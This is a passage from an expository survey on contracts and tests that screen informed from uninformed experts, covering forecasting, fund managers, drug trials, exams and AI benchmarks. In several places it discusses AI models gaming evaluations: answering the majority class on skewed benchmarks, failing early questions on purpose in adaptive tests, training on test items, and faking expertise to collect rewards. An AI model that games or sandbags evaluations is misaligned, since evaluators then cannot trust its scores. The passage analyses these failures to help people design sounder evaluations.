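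Forbidding random reports would achieve little, even though the proof seems to depend on them. The principal sees only one report and cannot tell whether a report of 1 came from knowledge or from a coin flip. Even an enforceable ban would deter only agents who refuse to form any belief. In the coin-flip example, an agent who assumes a probability of 0.5 expects 0.35 from reporting 1 without randomizing. Randomizing matters more in a long test, especially against an opponent who reacts to earlier forecasts. In such a test, the agent must also compute its strategy, which the theorem assumes it can do. The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra describes a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could factor large numbers.

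A principal with only one agent can check its report only against the outcome. A rival who may know the truth makes mimicry riskier, because the uninformed agent can't tell in advance what it has to match. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* uses this risk to build a contract that only informed agents accept. The advantage disappears if the agent knows how its rival forecasts, because comparing the two agents' forecasts is then equivalent to an ordinary single-agent test. The single-agent assumption is therefore realistic when there is no competitor or the competitor is predictable.

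For a single outcome, the theorem holds even with no limit on payments. A larger penalty for a wrong forecast also deters informed agents, who are sometimes wrong by bad luck, so the principal has to raise the rewards until they accept again, and then the uninformed agent accepts too. The theorem needs bounded losses only over long horizons, where the bound stops the principal from deferring the decisive payments forever. This assumption is realistic, since real contracts end at some point and can't take more than the agent has. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't game, but such tests put no common limit on how long ignorant forecasters can last before failing.

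### Fund managers and limited liability

In the theorem, the agent can't influence the outcome and gambles only on its report. An agent that produces the results itself can gamble with those instead. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, show that managers with no skill can collect much of the money meant for skilled ones. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game*, shows how an unskilled manager can reproduce any record of returns.

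Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 10% every year. An unskilled manager with a fund of \$100 million can try to copy that record by selling 110 million options, each of which pays the buyer \$1 if some unlikely market event occurs within the year. If the event has a probability of 1 in 11, the fair price is about 9 cents, so the sale brings in \$10 million. The fund now holds \$110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. There is a 10 in 11 chance that the event doesn't occur and the manager reports a gain of 10%, and a 1 in 11 chance that the fund loses everything.

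The chance of surviving five years in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^5 \approx 0.62,$$

and the chance of surviving ten is about 0.39. Until the crash, the record is identical to the skilled manager's. Investors who see only returns have no way to tell the two apart, even though the unskilled manager adds nothing on average: a 62% chance of \$161 million is worth the original \$100 million.

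The unskilled manager profits because of limited liability. Suppose the contract pays a fifth of the gains after five years and charges nothing for losses. The skilled manager receives \$12.2 million. The unskilled one has a 0.62 probability of receiving the same amount, so his expected pay is \$7.6 million, all of it from the investors. They are equally badly off whether he is a fraud or sincerely believes in the strategy.

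The usual reforms don't solve the problem. Paying bonuses only when the fund exceeds its previous peak has no effect, because this fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. The example already postpones the bonus to the end, so that reform doesn't help either. A manager required to keep some personal money in the fund places it in a fair bet, which costs nothing on average. A cautious manager might dislike the risk but could spread it by running several funds with independent bets.

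Penalties look more promising. Suppose the manager has to deposit \$1 for every dollar of potential penalty, and loses the deposit if the fund collapses within five years. For each dollar deposited, the unskilled manager has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing the dollar, so it accepts if the fee exceeds

$$\frac{0.38}{0.62} \approx 0.61.$$

The skilled manager never loses the deposit but could have invested that dollar at an extra 10% a year and gained 61 cents over the same period, so this manager also accepts only if the fee exceeds 0.61. Foster and Young show that, in this model, any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out skilled ones.

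That last argument depends on the deposit having another use. An AI model that risks points in training gives up no other investment. With a fee of 1 and a penalty of 2, the copyist would expect to lose about 0.14, while an agent who never fails would still accept. But very few agents never fail, and an able agent receives the same penalty for each honest failure.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones. Managers can still game postponed bonuses and clawbacks (which take back earlier pay after a loss) unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. For example, an investor who saw the 110 million options could detect the gaming before the crash.

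## Contracts that do turn uninformed agents away

The theorem requires several premises: any probability could be the true one, every informed agent has to accept, the agent's knowledge is fixed before it signs, and payments in the distant future hardly matter. Dropping just one of them can make screening possible, though the principal gives something up each time.

### When the average is not a possible truth

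In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (2011), Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues let the principal rule out some probabilities in advance, so the true probability belongs to a known set. An agent who knows no more than the principal can only average over that set, weighting each probability by how likely it seems to be the true one. Whitmeyer and Zhang explain that screening works if this average is outside the set.

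The set {0.1, 0.9}, the earlier example of a gap, passes if both values are equally likely. If we add 0.5 to the set and keep 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely, the average is still 0.5, but 0.5 is now a possible truth, so screening fails for the same reason as with the fair coin.

The weights matter as well as the set. Suppose 0.1 has weight 1/2, and 0.5 and 0.9 have weight 1/4 each. The average is then 0.4, which is outside the set. The principal can pay the Brier score of the agent's report, minus the score a report of 0.4 would have earned, minus a small fee. Before the fee, an honest agent with belief $p$ expects to earn $(p-0.4)^2$.

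| Agent | Expected payment before the fee | After a fee of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the probability is 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| Knows the probability is 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Knows the probability is 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Uninformed, believes 0.4 | 0 | −0.005 |

Any fee between 0 and 0.01 separates the uninformed agent from all the others. Multiplying every payment by 1,000 would make the differences large enough to matter but wouldn't make the contract more robust. An uninformed agent that weights the possibilities differently and arrives at 0.5 accepts the contract, so the principal needs to know what an uninformed agent would believe.

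A set is *convex* if it contains every average of its members. For a single event, a convex set of probabilities is an unbroken range, such as everything from 0.6 to 0.8, and screening fails on such a range whatever the weights. The impossibility proof also implicitly relies on convexity. In the proof, nature can randomize among the possible truths, which presents the agent with the same odds as their average. The proof needs an honest report that earns at least $\delta$ at those odds. The premise that every informed agent accepts the contract guarantees such a report only if the average is itself a possible truth.

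Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found the same dependence in auctions. Earlier work had shown that a seller can typically design an auction that leaves bidders no profit from their private information. Heifetz and Neeman show that this result depends on the family of prior beliefs being non-convex, and that it typically fails when the family is convex and a mild further condition holds.

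Babaioff and colleagues argue that knowing a hidden probability doesn't make someone a valuable expert, and they interpret the condition in terms of whether the agent's knowledge is useful. If the average is outside the set, an informed agent always disagrees with the principal's starting probability, and so knows something that could improve a decision. If the average is inside the set, the agent may have learned only that the principal's starting probability was right.

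An AI model with tools meets the condition most easily when the tools settle the question, as when it runs a program to see whether the program crashes. A literature search may not settle the question. If the principal starts with a probability of 0.3, a model that honestly does the research but finds two conflicting papers might also end up at 0.3. It would then refuse the same contracts as a model that had read nothing.

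### Rewarding a theory for ruling something out

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that evidence could refute it. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) bases a different kind of contract on this requirement. The agent receives $u$ for a theory that declares at least one outcome impossible, and pays $d$ if an outcome it rules out occurs.

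Their simplest example is a draw from an urn with balls of up to 10 colors. The agent receives 6 for naming a color that it says cannot be drawn, and loses 50 if that color is drawn. An agent who has looked inside names the rarest color, which has at most a 10% chance of being drawn, so it expects at least $6 - 5 = 1$. If the urn contains every color, this agent has to call a color impossible when it is only unlikely. An agent who has not looked names one of the 10 colors at random. Whatever the urn contains, that color has exactly a 10% chance of being drawn, so this agent also expects 1. Requiring the agent to rule out several colors doesn't help, because an uninformed agent can name those at random too.

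More data might seem to favor the principal, since a bad theory has more chances to fail. But suppose the outcomes are an endless string of zeros and ones. The agent can pick ten digits at random and announce that the first ten outcomes will not be exactly those. For the following eleven outcomes it rules out a random string of eleven digits, then one of twelve, and so on. The theory stays falsifiable forever, because another forbidden string is always still to come. Yet on any sequence of outcomes, the chance that it ever fails is at most

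$$\frac{1}{2^{10}} + \frac{1}{2^{11}} + \frac{1}{2^{12}} + \dots = \frac{1}{512}.$$

The agent gains on average as long as the penalty is less than 512 times the reward. If the principal sets a larger penalty, the agent starts with longer strings.

Olszewski and Sandroni define a *verification contract* as one in which money may change hands in either direction at the start, but the agent can only gain once data arrive. They prove that rewarding success in this way also fails to separate informed agents from uninformed ones, provided that total payments are bounded and payments in the distant future are small. They find that an agent who judges every option by its worst case will not pay even a small amount to become informed.

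Suppose a contract pays 1 if the data fall within a range to which the agent's own theory gave a 95% chance. An informed agent expects 0.95 minus the cost of learning. An ignorant agent can randomize over theories and bring its expected payoff as close to 0.95 as it likes, whatever the data turn out to be. Here the result doesn't depend on extreme caution. An agent with a definite belief also expects its own theory to pass 95% of the time, and learning more would not raise that number. If a designer rewarded an AI model only for being consistent with the data, the model would have no reason to run an experiment first.

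### Paying for the ability to find out

Whitmeyer and Zhang keep the reward and penalty of the falsification contract but change what makes an agent an expert. The informed agent in the theorem already knows the true probability, whereas in their model neither agent knows the answer at the start, and the expert is the one who can investigate. The agent receives $u$, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays $d$ if that outcome occurs.

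In their example, an agent that considers two outcomes equally likely has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty. A pilot study reduces this to 3/8. A study that moved the agent's belief to either 3/8 or 5/8 would do that, for instance, because the agent could then name whichever outcome had become less likely. Let the study cost 0.3, with $d = 5$ and $u = 2.45$. An expert who runs the study expects

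$$2.45 - \tfrac{3}{8}\times 5 - 0.3 = 0.275,$$

while an uninformed agent with the same beliefs expects

$$2.45 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = -0.05.$$

The expert accepts and the uninformed agent refuses, even though they start with identical beliefs. With a penalty of 5, the study saves the expert one eighth of the penalty, or 0.625, which is more than the study costs, so any $u$ between 2.175 and 2.5 separates the two agents. With a penalty of 2, the study would save only 0.25, and no value of $u$ would separate them.

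This contract still turns away an agent who knows that a coin is fair. A pilot study can't improve the agent's odds of predicting a fair toss, so that agent also expects to lose 0.05. The contract works when there is more to learn about the outcome and the expert can learn it.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract makes the uninformed agent refuse under every belief. The simplest case is an agent who is already certain. It expects to learn nothing from a study, so the ability to run one is worth nothing to it. An expert and an uninformed agent who are equally certain therefore value every contract equally, and if the expert accepts, so does the uninformed agent.

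In the example, the uninformed agent refuses only at beliefs between 0.49 and 0.51. An agent who gives one outcome a 40% chance expects $2.45 - 2 = 0.45$ from naming it without any research. An expert who believes 0.4 would skip the study too, since running it would lower the expert's expected payoff to 0.275. Raising the stakes to $d = 50$ and $u = 19.5$ helps with both problems. The uninformed agent then refuses at any belief between 0.39 and 0.61, and an expert in that range finds the study worth running. But an agent who names the wrong outcome now loses 30.5, so limited liability is again an obstacle.

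Whitmeyer and Zhang also consider uninformed agents who can learn a little. If such an agent has a free but cruder study that cuts its chance of paying from 1/2 to 7/16, it expects to gain about 0.26 at the original payments and accepts. To deter it, the principal would have to set $u$ between 2.175 and 2.1875, or raise the stakes. At $d = 50$, the workable range for $u$ is 19.05 to 21.875. The contract depends on how much better the expert's research is than what anyone could do, so it separates a good investigator from a mediocre one only if the stakes are large enough.

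Of the single-agent results, this one best fits an AI model with tools. The cost of 0.3 could be computing time or a limited budget of searches, and the study could be running a test suite. Two models with the same tools and the same initial guess may differ greatly in how well they use the tools, and the contract separates them on that basis before either starts. This requires each model to judge its own research ability accurately. A model that overrates itself accepts, spends 0.3 on a study that teaches it nothing, and still names the wrong outcome half the time, so it loses 0.35 on average instead of gaining the 0.275 it expected.

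### Waiting for the black swan

Olszewski and Sandroni also draw a contrast with *refutation contracts*, under which, once data arrive, the agent can only lose. The falsification contract is a refutation contract that fails to turn uninformed agents away, but they construct another that succeeds. Their construction drops the assumption that distant payments hardly matter.

Popper's standard example was the claim that all swans are white. Suppose the principal observes one swan per period, forever, and the agent announces a theory of their colors. Under any theory, the probability that the first non-white swan comes after at least $m$ white ones shrinks toward zero as $m$ grows. The principal picks an $m$ that makes this probability less than 1% under the agent's own theory, pays the agent 0.02 at the start, and charges the agent 1 if the first non-white swan does come after at least $m$ white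 ones.

If the agent's theory is that each swan has a 90% chance of being white, $m$ is 44. If the chance is 99%, $m$ is 459. An informed agent pays the charge less than 1% of the time, so it expects to gain at least 0.01. The risk for an uninformed agent is that the first non-white swan arrives after its own $m$. It can randomize over theories with larger and larger values of $m$, but for any such lottery there is some number that $m$ exceeds less than 2% of the time. If the first non-white swan arrives after that many white ones, the agent almost certainly pays.

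The minmax theorem fails here for the same reason it fails in a game where two players each name a number and the larger number wins. Whoever moves second can always win, so the order of moves matters even if the players randomize. In the impossibility proof, discounting and bounded payments prevented this failure by making it irrelevant whether something happened in period 10,000 or period 20,000.

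This contract has little practical value. The principal may have to wait forever, and Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that the uninformed agent fails only on sequences that begin with a long white run. The contract also deters only an agent that fears the worst case. An agent with any definite belief, however poorly founded, can announce that belief and expect to gain. A model in training faces a finite number of episodes and updates on the rewards it receives, so a penalty that might arrive after any number of periods would rarely affect it.

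According to *Claim Validation* (2014), experts can strategically avoid rejection if they are free to remain skeptical of general claims whatever the evidence, but a tester can reject them if they must conclude that a claim with sufficient evidence is likely to be true. Like the restricted set of probabilities, this rule helps by excluding some theories in advance, so the principal has to be confident that the excluded theories are false.

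### Contracts that only prevent harm

A principal may not need to know which agents are informed if the uninformed ones can do no damage. *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) presents a contract that requires only a single outcome. Under this contract, an informed agent reports honestly and an uninformed one repeats what the principal already believed.

Joshua Teitelbaum, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, an online law journal, applies it to a company that wants to know whether the tax authority will disallow a deduction. The fee has a fixed part and a variable part, which is the improvement in the Brier score over the company's own starting probability. If the company starts at 0.3, the variable part is as follows.

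| Report | Deduction disallowed | Deduction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.55 |

An agent who knows that the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.8, and expects to earn 0.25 on top of the fixed fee. An agent who knows nothing and judges each report by its worst outcome reports 0.3, the only report that can't lose. Randomizing doesn't help this time. If the true probability were 0.3, every other report would lose on average. Any random choice among those reports would too, so it must lose in at least one of the two outcomes.

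The theorem still holds, because the uninformed agent accepts the contract and collects the fixed fee. The company wastes the fee, but the report doesn't change what the company believes. Teitelbaum considers extreme caution the strongest assumption behind the result, and defends it as sensible for a charlatan who has no idea of the true odds. But an agent with an unfounded hunch of 0.6 reports 0.6, expecting to gain 0.09.

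If the evidence available to that agent supports only 0.3, it loses 0.09 on average instead. In a one-off contract, the loss comes too late to help the principal. In training, where a model faces thousands of similar questions, repeated losses would push it back toward the principal's starting probability, so the model need not be cautious at the start. Repeating that probability then works like abstaining. The contract also rewards research. If running some code would settle a question on which the principal starts at 0.3, the model gains 0.21 on average by running it, and will do so whenever that gain outweighs the effort.

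Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, apply a similar idea to theories about long sequences of events. They prove that there is a test that passes a true theory, and passes a false one only if adopting it in place of the principal's initial theory would cause no substantial harm. Olszewski and Peski point out that this result is of limited use because the test produces a result only after an infinite sequence of events and calculates the expected harm using the principal's initial theory. If that theory is badly wrong, advice that it predicts to be harmless may be harmful. When several principals hold different initial theories, the outcome depends on the version of the test. In some versions, they collectively reject most theories, including true ones. In others, they accept the true theories and reject the false ones.

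### Keeping an agent while its advice pays

Olszewski and Peski's contract is closer to ordinary employment. In each period the agent makes a forecast and the principal acts on it. By working, the agent gives up an outside wage $w$, which can also represent the cost of finding out the probability. Before starting, the agent chooses the length of a grace period during which the principal cannot dismiss it. After that, the principal dismisses it permanently once the average benefit of its advice, compared with what the principal would have done alone, no longer exceeds $w$. While employed, the agent receives $w$ plus a small share of any surplus.

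If neither side discounts the future, only long-run averages count. A principal with an informed agent then gets almost as much as if the agent were honest and worked for its outside wage. With an uninformed agent, the principal does almost no worse than with no agent at all. The grace period protects an informed agent from dismissal after early bad luck, and the agent can judge how much protection it needs. An uninformed agent can also choose a long grace period, but the damage it does in a finite number of periods does not affect the long-run average. The agent never has to pay the principal, so the contract respects limited liability.

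The dismissal rule also avoids the need to set a pass mark for the Brier score, where the right mark depends on how unpredictable the weather is. The rule only requires the advice to beat the principal's default action by enough to cover the wage. An honest forecaster of coin tosses fails that standard, and the principal loses nothing useful by dismissing it.

With discounting, the principal again faces a tradeoff between limiting losses from uninformed agents and keeping the gains from informed ones. Take a single decision, with an outside wage of zero, in which acting on good advice earns the principal 6, acting on bad advice costs 12, and doing nothing earns 0. If the agent takes a 5% share of gains and losses, the principal keeps 5.7 of the 6 but bears 11.4 of the 12. If the agent's share is 95%, the principal's loss falls to 0.6, but the gain falls to 0.3, so hiring an informed agent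 is hardly worthwhile. Olszewski and Peski prove that for any fixed rate of discounting, no menu of contracts comes arbitrarily close to the ideal in both respects.

For very patient parties, the answer depends on whether the principal can rehire an agent after a period without its advice. The paper's example has two periods, the payoffs above and an outside wage of 1. One agent knows that the first period is a coin toss, and that if it comes up heads, the second will too. Its advice is useful only in the second period after heads in the first. If a gap in employment ends the relationship, the principal has to employ this agent from the start. To protect itself from impostors, the principal must pay almost nothing after tails and, to compensate the agent, about 3 after heads. But another agent, who knows that both periods will be heads, can take the same contract and collect 3 when it would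 earn only 2 in outside wages. If the principal can hire the first agent for the second period alone, it pays slightly more than 1 and avoids this problem.

AI models fit the second case well, since a developer can suspend a model's permissions and restore them later, and can use the model only when a search or an experiment seems worthwhile. The grace period corresponds to a trial deployment. However, the proof assumes a fixed limit on how much any one decision can gain or lose. Without that limit, a single action during the trial could do more damage than any number of later successes could make up for, and dismissing the model afterwards would not undo it.

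## Menus of tests and the option to answer "unsure"

Testing the agent before deployment is safer than a trial deployment, which exposes the principal to the agent's mistakes. If the principal offers a choice of tests, it can learn from the agent's choice before seeing any result, because an agent that has low confidence in its work has a reason to avoid a test with a large penalty for failure.

### A lenient test and a strict test

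Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, apply this idea to a regulator that approves products such as new drugs. Each drug is either good or worthless. Nobody knows which, but the company that developed it has a private estimate $q$ of the probability that it is worthless. The regulator publishes a menu of contracts, each with a pass threshold $\tau$ for a trial, a reward $R$ that the company receives if the drug passes, and an entry cost $C$ that it pays to run the trial. A worthless drug passes with probability $\tau$, and a good one passes with a higher probability $\beta(\tau)$. The company therefore expects

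$$R\left[q\,\tau + (1-q)\,\beta(\tau)\right] - C,$$

which is a straight line in $q$ that slopes downward.

Suppose the reward is always 10. A lenient test passes 10% of worthless drugs and 90% of good ones, and costs 3 to enter. A strict test passes 1% and 60%, and costs 1. The lenient test is then worth $6 - 8q$ to the company, and the strict one is worth $5 - 5.9q$.

| Probability that the drug is worthless | Lenient test | Strict test | What the company does |
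|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.82 | takes the lenient test |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.87 | takes the strict test |
| 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.31 | stays out |

Companies switch from the lenient test to the strict one at a $q$ of about 0.48, and stay out above about 0.85.

The regulator wants this sorting. If it offered only the lenient test, the company with $q = 0.7$ would still apply, and about 21% of the drugs approved from companies like it would be worthless. The strict test reduces that to under 4%. But if the regulator offered only the strict test, it would approve 60% of the good drugs from companies with $q = 0.2$, when it could safely approve 90%. The company with $q = 0.9$ is too risky even for the strict test, because 13% of the drugs approved from companies like it would be worthless.

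The sorting depends on the lenient test being more expensive. If both tests had the same cost and reward, every company would take the lenient one. Raising the reward for the strict test wouldn't help. At equal costs and a reward of 17 for the strict test, the confident company ($q = 0.2$) would take the strict test and the doubtful company ($q = 0.7$) would take the lenient one, the reverse of the intended sorting. This happens because the stricter threshold cuts the confident company's chance of passing by about a third and the doubtful company's by almost half, so the higher reward appeals more to the confident company. Shi and colleagues show that menus with equal entry costs have this problem for most common tests.

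### How the menu relates to scoring rules

Each test is a bet on the drug. On average, the lenient test earns the company 6 if the drug is good and loses it 2 if the drug is worthless. The strict test earns 5 if the drug is good and loses 0.9 if it is worthless. As under the Brier score, the company's expected payoff $G(q)$ follows the upper edge of the lines for these bets.

The construction also works in reverse. The regulator decides which threshold $\tau_p$ it wants for a company that assigns probability $p$ to its drug being worthless. It then chooses any smooth function $G$ that is strictly convex, decreasing and never negative, and sets

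$$R_p = \frac{-G'(p)}{\beta(\tau_p) - \tau_p}, \qquad C_p = R_p\left[p\,\tau_p + (1-p)\,\beta(\tau_p)\right] - G(p).$$

Each company then does best by taking the contract meant for it. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that separates companies this way comes from some convex $G$, with a suitable version of convexity when there are only a few types.

A scoring rule pays according to what happened, but the regulator never finds out whether the drug was good, so it has to pay according to a trial that is sometimes wrong. To set the payments, it needs to know how often good drugs pass the trial. In the paper's simulations, overestimating how well the drugs work can let through far too many worthless ones, while underestimating it does almost no harm. It is therefore safer to design the menu for the weakest effect a good drug might plausibly have.

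The regulator also needs control over the payments. If the market fixes the reward, the regulator can separate companies only through entry costs, and this works only where a looser threshold raises the chance of approval more for good drugs than for worthless ones. In the example, it raises that chance by 30 percentage points for good drugs and 9 for worthless ones. At very loose thresholds, further loosening helps worthless drugs more, so the regulator can't separate the most confident companies from each other.

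With full control, the regulator can sort companies at almost no extra expense over a single contract, because a confident company values the looser threshold in itself. If the lenient test cost 3.5, the company with $q = 0.2$ would expect 3.9 from it, only 0.08 more than from the strict test. Because the company would lose so little by choosing the wrong test, a small miscalculation could undo the sorting.

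The menu, like an entry fee on a scoring rule, can't screen out an overconfident company, because that company also takes the lenient test. But the trial still rejects 90% of worthless drugs.

### The best test of a single fact

Examiners usually can't charge or pay candidates, and can only decide who passes. Dasgupta (2023), in *Screening Knowledge*, asks which test of a single true-or-false statement is best for such an examiner. The candidate has a private belief about the statement and wants to pass. The examiner wants to pass high-quality candidates, and quality is correlated with knowledge. The test can have any number of answers, and the chance of passing can depend on both the answer and whether the statement is true.

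One might expect the best test to ask for a probability and reward it with something like the Brier score. Dasgupta proves that the examiner never needs more than three possible answers. Unless it is best to pass or fail everyone, the best test takes one of these forms:

- **True-false:** a correct answer passes and a wrong one fails.
- **Weighted true-false:** one of the two answers earns partial credit, either when it is correct or when it is wrong.
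- **True-false-unsure:** the candidate can also answer "unsure" for partial credit.

Partial credit means a chance of passing, or a fraction of a point for candidates who maximize their expected points. The examiner's expected payoff is linear in these chances, so at least one best test is at a corner of the set of tests that reward honesty. In a corner test, the chance of passing changes at no more than two levels of belief, so the test has at most three answers. The Brier score is in the interior of the set. It reveals more about the candidate's exact belief, but it gives middling chances to many candidates whom the examiner would rather clearly pass or fail.

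The result extends to exams with many questions if the examiner scores each question separately and adds up the points. It can fail for cautious candidates, for whom the best test may have many more possible answers.

### Why an obvious correct answer may earn less

In one of Dasgupta's examples, a teacher draws a statement from a question bank in which three quarters of the statements are true, and the students know this. No student's evidence is strong enough to lower the probability of "true" below one half. On an ordinary true-false test they would all answer "true", so the teacher would learn nothing about who had studied.

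The teacher wants students to answer "true" only if their own evidence points that way, that is, if their belief is above 3/4. Two sets of credits achieve this.

| | Credit if the statement is true | Credit if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced credit: answer "true" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reduced credit: answer "false" | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus: answer "true" | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus: answer "false" | 2/3 | 1 |

A student who thinks "true" has a 3/4 chance of being correct has the same expected score for either answer, which is 1/4 with reduced credit and 3/4 with the bonus. Under both schemes, students who give "true" a higher chance than that answer "true", and the rest answer "false". The teacher gives more credit for the less obvious answer because getting the obvious one right shows little about what a student has learned.

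Reducing the credit for the obvious answer is better if the examiner would fail everyone without a test, and the bonus is better if it would pass everyone. Students might reasonably complain about either scheme, since the first can fail a correct answer and the second can pass a wrong one. Dasgupta shows that if the examiner must give full credit to the most confident correct answers, the best test still has at most three options.

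### When "unsure" deserves credit

Credit for "unsure" helps when strong and weak students have no idea about equally often but differ in how often they are confidently wrong. Suppose half the students are strong, and half the statements they judge are true. Among strong students, 50% are confident and right, and 50% have no idea. Among weak students, 30% are confident and right, 20% are confident and wrong, and 50% have no idea. The students don't know which group they belong to. The examiner gains 2 by passing a strong student and loses 1 by passing a weak one.

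| Test | Strong students who pass | Weak students who pass | Examiner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone passes) | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| True-false | 75% | 55% | 0.475 |
| True-false-unsure, with 0.8 credit for "unsure" | 90% | 70% | 0.55 |

Only weak students make confident mistakes, so the examiner wants to fail anyone who makes one. In this class, having no idea reveals nothing about a student's ability, and the examiner gains 0.5 on average by passing a student who has no idea, so it would like to pass all such students. But confident students are right only 80% of the time. If "unsure" earned more than 0.8, they would choose it too, and the examiner could no longer catch their mistakes.

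The examiner can't use this option to punish ignorance, because a student with no idea can guess and pass half the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, no student would choose "unsure" for less than 0.5. A credit of 0.8 creates the same incentives as awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "unsure" and −4 for a wrong answer. Under either scheme, a student gains by answering only when their confidence is above 0.8.

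### Choosing the question

An examiner who can also choose the question does not need the "unsure" option. Suppose that, in the same class, only one statement in five is true and the students know this. A student with no other information now answers "false" and is right 80% of the time, the same chance of passing that "unsure" gave. A student with strong evidence for "true" now believes the statement is true with probability one half, and is just willing to answer "true". The examiner then gets a payoff of 0.55 from the plain true-false test.

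If only one statement in ten is true, "false" is still the more likely answer even when there is strong evidence for "true". Everyone therefore answers "false" on a plain true-false test, and the best weighted test earns the examiner only 0.525. Dasgupta proves in general that an examiner does best with a question that has no such obvious answer, though the two answers don't have to be exactly equally likely, and that a plain true-false test is then enough.

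### When one test is enough

Letting candidates choose a test is less useful when the tests have no entry costs. *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* (Hancart, 2022) studies an examiner who accepts or rejects candidates, all of whom want to be accepted. If the examiner wants to accept only one type of candidate, a single test is enough, whatever tests are available. Anyone who chose a different test from that type would reveal that the examiner should reject them, so all candidates choose the same test. More generally, the examiner never needs more tests than there are types it wants to accept.

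Even with several acceptable types, one test is enough if the tests differ only in difficulty and the examiner wants everyone above some level of ability. This doesn't apply to the example of the two drug trials, because those trials also had different entry costs. Without that difference, a doubtful company would have no reason to choose the strict trial.

Hancart gives an example in which a choice does help. Some good students do badly on a university's admissions test. They pass half the time, while unsuitable applicants pass two thirds of the time and the other good students always pass. The university lets applicants skip the test and accepts two thirds of those who do. The good students who test badly skip it, which raises their chance of admission from 1/2 to 2/3. Some unsuitable applicants skip it too, but their chance is 2/3 either way, so the university gains overall. This is an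 equilibrium only if enough unsuitable applicants skip the test to make the university indifferent between accepting and rejecting those who skip. If only good students skipped it, the university would accept everyone who did, and every unsuitable applicant would then skip it too.

A choice of tests can also help when there are two skills and each test measures only one. Hancart proves that offering both tests is always better than offering one if the examiner wants anyone who is excellent at either skill, since candidates can pick the test that suits them. An examiner who requires both skills sometimes does better with a single test.

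### Harder questions after a success

An adaptive test gives candidates a choice even if it offers no menu, because they can change the later questions by failing an early one. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) gives an example with three questions and two kinds of task. An expert always succeeds at task A and succeeds at task B 20% of the time. A moderately able candidate, whom the examiner also wants to pass, succeeds at A 20% of the time and at B 15% of the time. An unsuitable candidate succeeds at A 10% of the time and at B 1% of the time.

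If everyone tried their best, the examiner would start with task A. After a success, the examiner would assign task A again to confirm that the candidate is an expert, and a candidate who then failed would need to succeed at task B to pass. After an initial failure, the candidate would get two attempts at task B and need only one success to pass. The moderately able candidate has a 16% chance of passing after an initial success and a 28% chance after an initial failure, so this candidate does better by failing the first task on purpose.

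Deliberate failure doesn't always hurt the examiner. In this example it makes an acceptable candidate more likely to pass, and in another, the examiner does best with a test that leads some candidates to fail on purpose. But the examiner can no longer take a failure as evidence of low ability.

Deb and Stewart also find that the problem disappears if one kind of task is the most informative and every acceptable candidate is at least as good as every unacceptable one at every task. The examiner can then use that kind of task throughout and pass anyone who succeeds often enough. No candidate gains by failing, and offering a menu of tests adds nothing.

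### Designing an AI benchmark

These four models suggest some design choices for AI benchmarks, though none was built for them. The drug example applies most directly to a developer that submits a model for approval and knows more about its reliability than the evaluator does. The evaluator could offer a lenient test with a high, nonrefundable fee and a strict test with a low one. It would need to know how often reliable and unreliable models pass each test. It would also have to stop the developer from training the model on the test questions, since Shi and colleagues assume that agents can't influence the results.

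A menu would help much less if the model could choose its own test without penalty. It could still be useful for a benchmark meant to find models that are excellent at either programming or mathematics, but a menu of easy and hard programming tests would be no better than the best single test.

A model can score well on a benchmark with a skewed answer key by always giving the most common answer. If 75% of the programs in a bug-finding benchmark contain a bug, for example, a model that always answers "bug" scores 75%. The simplest remedy is to include equal numbers of programs with and without bugs. If that isn't possible, the benchmark can give one third of a point for a correct "bug" answer and a full point for a correct "no bug" answer. A model that always gives either answer then averages 0.25 points per program.

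The right amount of credit for "unsure" depends on which models choose it. If strong and weak models are about equally likely to have no idea of the answer, but weak ones make more confident mistakes, generous credit for "unsure" can help separate them. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) constructs proper scoring rules for the same three answers.

Researchers have tried some alternative scoring schemes on AI models, though not menus of tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six schemes from education research to 31 language models on multiple-choice questions. One scheme, negative marking, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-1/(n-1)$ for a wrong answer when there are $n$ options. It ranked the models much as plain accuracy did, and strong GPT models rarely abstained. The size of the penalty may be partly why. With four options, a model raises its expected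 score by answering whenever it is more than 25% confident, so abstaining is as good as answering only when the model has no idea which option is correct.

Another of the schemes, confidence-based marking, offers a menu of three bets. The first earns 1 point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, the second earns 2 or loses 2, and the third earns 3 or loses 6. The second bet becomes the best choice at a confidence of 2/3 and the third at 4/5, so the scheme distinguishes between levels of confidence that negative marking treats alike. It also produced rankings close to those based on accuracy. Asking models to rule out wrong options, or to keep trying until they were right, changed the rankings more.

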